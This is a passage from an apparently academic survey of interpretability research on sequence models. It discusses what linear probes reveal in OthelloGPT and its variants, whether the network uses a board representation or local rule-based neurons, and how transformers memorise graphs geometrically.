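*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) applies the test to text closer to ordinary language. A hidden variable with eight states, arranged in a ring, influenced the text a teacher model generated, and a student model learned from that text alone. A linear map fitted on 4,000 documents could recover an ideal observer's beliefs from the student's residual stream in 1,000 others. But $R^2$ was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often. Most of the fit may therefore come from recognising the current state, and only the rest from learning which state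 tends to follow which.

### How OthelloGPT encodes squares and colours

OthelloGPT labels discs as "mine" or "theirs", and a linear probe for the board needs 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a common structure behind them. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and converts the residual stream into a matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

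$$r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

The probe, which represented each square with 52 numbers and each label with two, was 99% accurate. The label vectors separate empty squares from occupied ones along one axis and "mine" from "theirs" along another, and the square vectors roughly reproduce the layout of the board. When Lee and colleagues edited this representation to change a disc, the model's predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require, even when they changed several discs at once.

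They also recovered the ordinary linear probes from the new one, but part of that match is guaranteed. A linear probe's answer depends only on the differences between the three label scores, so it needs just two directions per square, or 128 in all. With 64 numbers per square and two per label, the new probe can reproduce any 128 directions, so a close match at that size isn't evidence about OthelloGPT. The same is true of a version that splits each square into a row and a column with eight numbers each. The evidence for shared structure is that 52 numbers per square work as well as 64. That is a modest saving, but the map of the board in the square vectors also suggests shared structure.

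The model's representation of the board also carries over between games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on ordinary Othello mixed with one of three variants. In the first, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. In the second, flanked discs disappear and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. The third keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles which token stands for which square.

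Probes for ordinary Othello and for the first variant pointed in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For the variant with disappearing discs, the similarity was 0.67. For both variants, a probe trained on one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own probe. For scrambled tokens, the similarity was 0.03, but it rose to 0.98 after a rotation. The same procedure brings random directions to 0.68, so the procedure itself accounts for some of the rise, though far from all of it.

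Circuit sharing probably explains much of the similarity between the two games' representations, since both games train the same weights. The representations differed where the rules conflict, and differed more on squares where a conflict is more likely. We would expect this if the gradient separates a shared representation only where predictions depend on the difference.

### A board or a collection of local rules?

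Some researchers think OthelloGPT represents the board internally and uses that representation to predict moves, because linear probes can recover the state of almost every square and editing the represented board changes the predicted moves correctly. Others think it applies many local rules and that the board found by probes is partly a by-product. They point to rule-like neurons and to the fine-tuning test, in which Vafa and colleagues found that the network often treats different boards as the same.

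*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* gives the most complete catalogue of such rules. It fits each neuron with a decision tree that has at most four yes-or-no questions in a row about the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in the neuron's activity. Replacing neurons like these with their trees hardly changed the predicted moves, but deleting them made the predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

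A finer test deleted only the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a certain diagonal. Across the 48 squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of the cases where a different pattern did. The neurons clearly contribute to the moves their trees describe, but the probability usually stayed above that level, so the network must have other ways to predict the same move.

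These rules still depend on the model's representation of the board. The trees take the owner of each square as input, and they work about as well when a probe reads the owner from the residual stream. In OthelloGPT, the earlier layers supply the facts needed for a rule such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". The two sides therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about how complete and reliable the board representation is.

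A bias towards useful squares could make the same network look like either. Suppose a neuron detects the rule above by computing

$$n = \max(0,\; e + t + m - 2.5)$$

where $e$, $t$ and $m$ are 1 if the network represents C0 as empty, D1 as theirs and E2 as mine, and 0 otherwise. If all three hold, $n$ is 0.5, and a slightly stronger $t$ raises it. The loss on the next move can then train the representation of D1. If C0 is occupied, $n$ is 0 and a small change in $t$ has no effect, so no gradient reaches D1 through this neuron. With many such rules, direct learning would sharpen D1 on boards where a line through it matters, and leave it to pre-caching and circuit sharing on the rest.

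A probe scored on every square would then recover an almost complete board. A test of which boards the network treats alike would show that it responds mostly to the parts of the board that decide the next move. This account fits the near-zero direct influence on useless squares, but it doesn't explain all of the second side's evidence, because most of the boards that Vafa and colleagues' transformer treated alike had different legal moves.

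An untested prediction of this account is that direct influence should be larger for discs that currently make a move legal than for discs that currently prevent one, unless other neurons specialise in ruling moves out. Suppose C0 is empty and D1 and E2 are both mine. Flipping D1 would make C0 legal, so D1 counts as useful, but the neuron is off and passes back no gradient.

### Global structure from local predictions

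The features discussed so far describe the current sequence. A network also stores facts in its weights, and there too it can learn more than is needed for its predictions. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise a fixed graph one edge at a time, with a node as the input and one of its neighbours as the correct answer.

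A lookup table is enough to store a graph's edges. Each node $u$ gets an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, a matrix $W$ records which pairs are neighbours, and the score for answering $v$ given $u$ is $\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v)$. The vectors themselves then contain no information about the graph. Geometric memory, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the alternative, arranges the vectors so that the score is simply $\Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$. Nodes a few steps apart end up closer together than nodes on opposite sides of the graph, even if the nearby nodes never occur together in training.

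Transformers and Mamba models tended to learn the geometric solution, which made a hard path-finding task easy. The networks memorised star-shaped graphs like those of Bachmann and Nagarajan in advance, instead of being given them in the input, and also trained on some of the paths. They could then find the way to end nodes whose full paths they had never seen.

A simplified calculation shows how local training can produce global distances. Start with unrelated vectors of length one, and at each step add to every node's vector $\eta$ times the sum of its neighbours' vectors. If $A$ is the table of edges, with 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, the similarities after $k$ steps are

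$$\Phi_k \Phi_k^\top = (I + \eta A)^{2k}$$

Expanding the power gives terms in $A^2$, $A^3$ and so on, which count paths of two steps, three steps and more. For four nodes in a line, with $\eta = 0.1$ and ten steps, the cosine similarity between the first node and the second, third and fourth is 0.92, 0.66 and 0.41. Similarity falls with distance along the whole line, even though only neighbours attracted each other.

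This leaves out the half of the real loss that pushes non-neighbours apart, which could in principle remove the long-range similarities. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the similarities persist in a simple two-layer model trained with the full loss. The usual explanations don't account for this, because the geometry appears without any training on paths, without a limit on the size of the vectors, and on graphs where storing it takes as much information as storing the lookup table. They did not determine the cause in transformers.

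The distance between two nodes that are not neighbours is NTP-useless by the strict definition, since the lookup table predicts equally well without it. The two-layer model still learns this distance. Pre-caching can't explain this, because the model makes one prediction from one node and has no later position to prepare for. The feature comes from the immediate loss, because each node's vector has to suit all of its neighbours at once. The rule that NTP-useless features lack a direct part can therefore fail, because gradient descent may settle on a predictor that computes a feature it doesn't need.

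### Weak, readable and unused features

A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks a feature. In the process with two random bits, a probe on any single layer would have missed belief states that all the layers together contained. In the walker networks, a probe near the output would have missed coordinates that were clearly detectable after the first attention step. Researchers should therefore probe the middle layers, and combinations of layers, before concluding that a useless feature is absent.

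A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Kim gives the example of a design by Monea and colleagues that has separate slots for storage and prediction. In this design, the network cannot use the last layer's output at a storage slot because nothing reads it. A probe could still recover the previous token there, and removing that layer's contribution at the storage slots did not hurt the network's performance.

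It is unknown whether OthelloGPT uses its stored record of useless squares. Lee and colleagues tested only edits that change the set of legal moves, since no other edit should alter the next prediction, so their successful interventions are evidence only about the useful squares. Researchers could test the useless ones by flipping a disc in the residual stream at one move and checking the predictions a few moves later, when the disc affects which moves are legal. If the later predictions follow the edit, the network uses its stored record of the disc; otherwise, it works out the disc's colour again from the list of moves.
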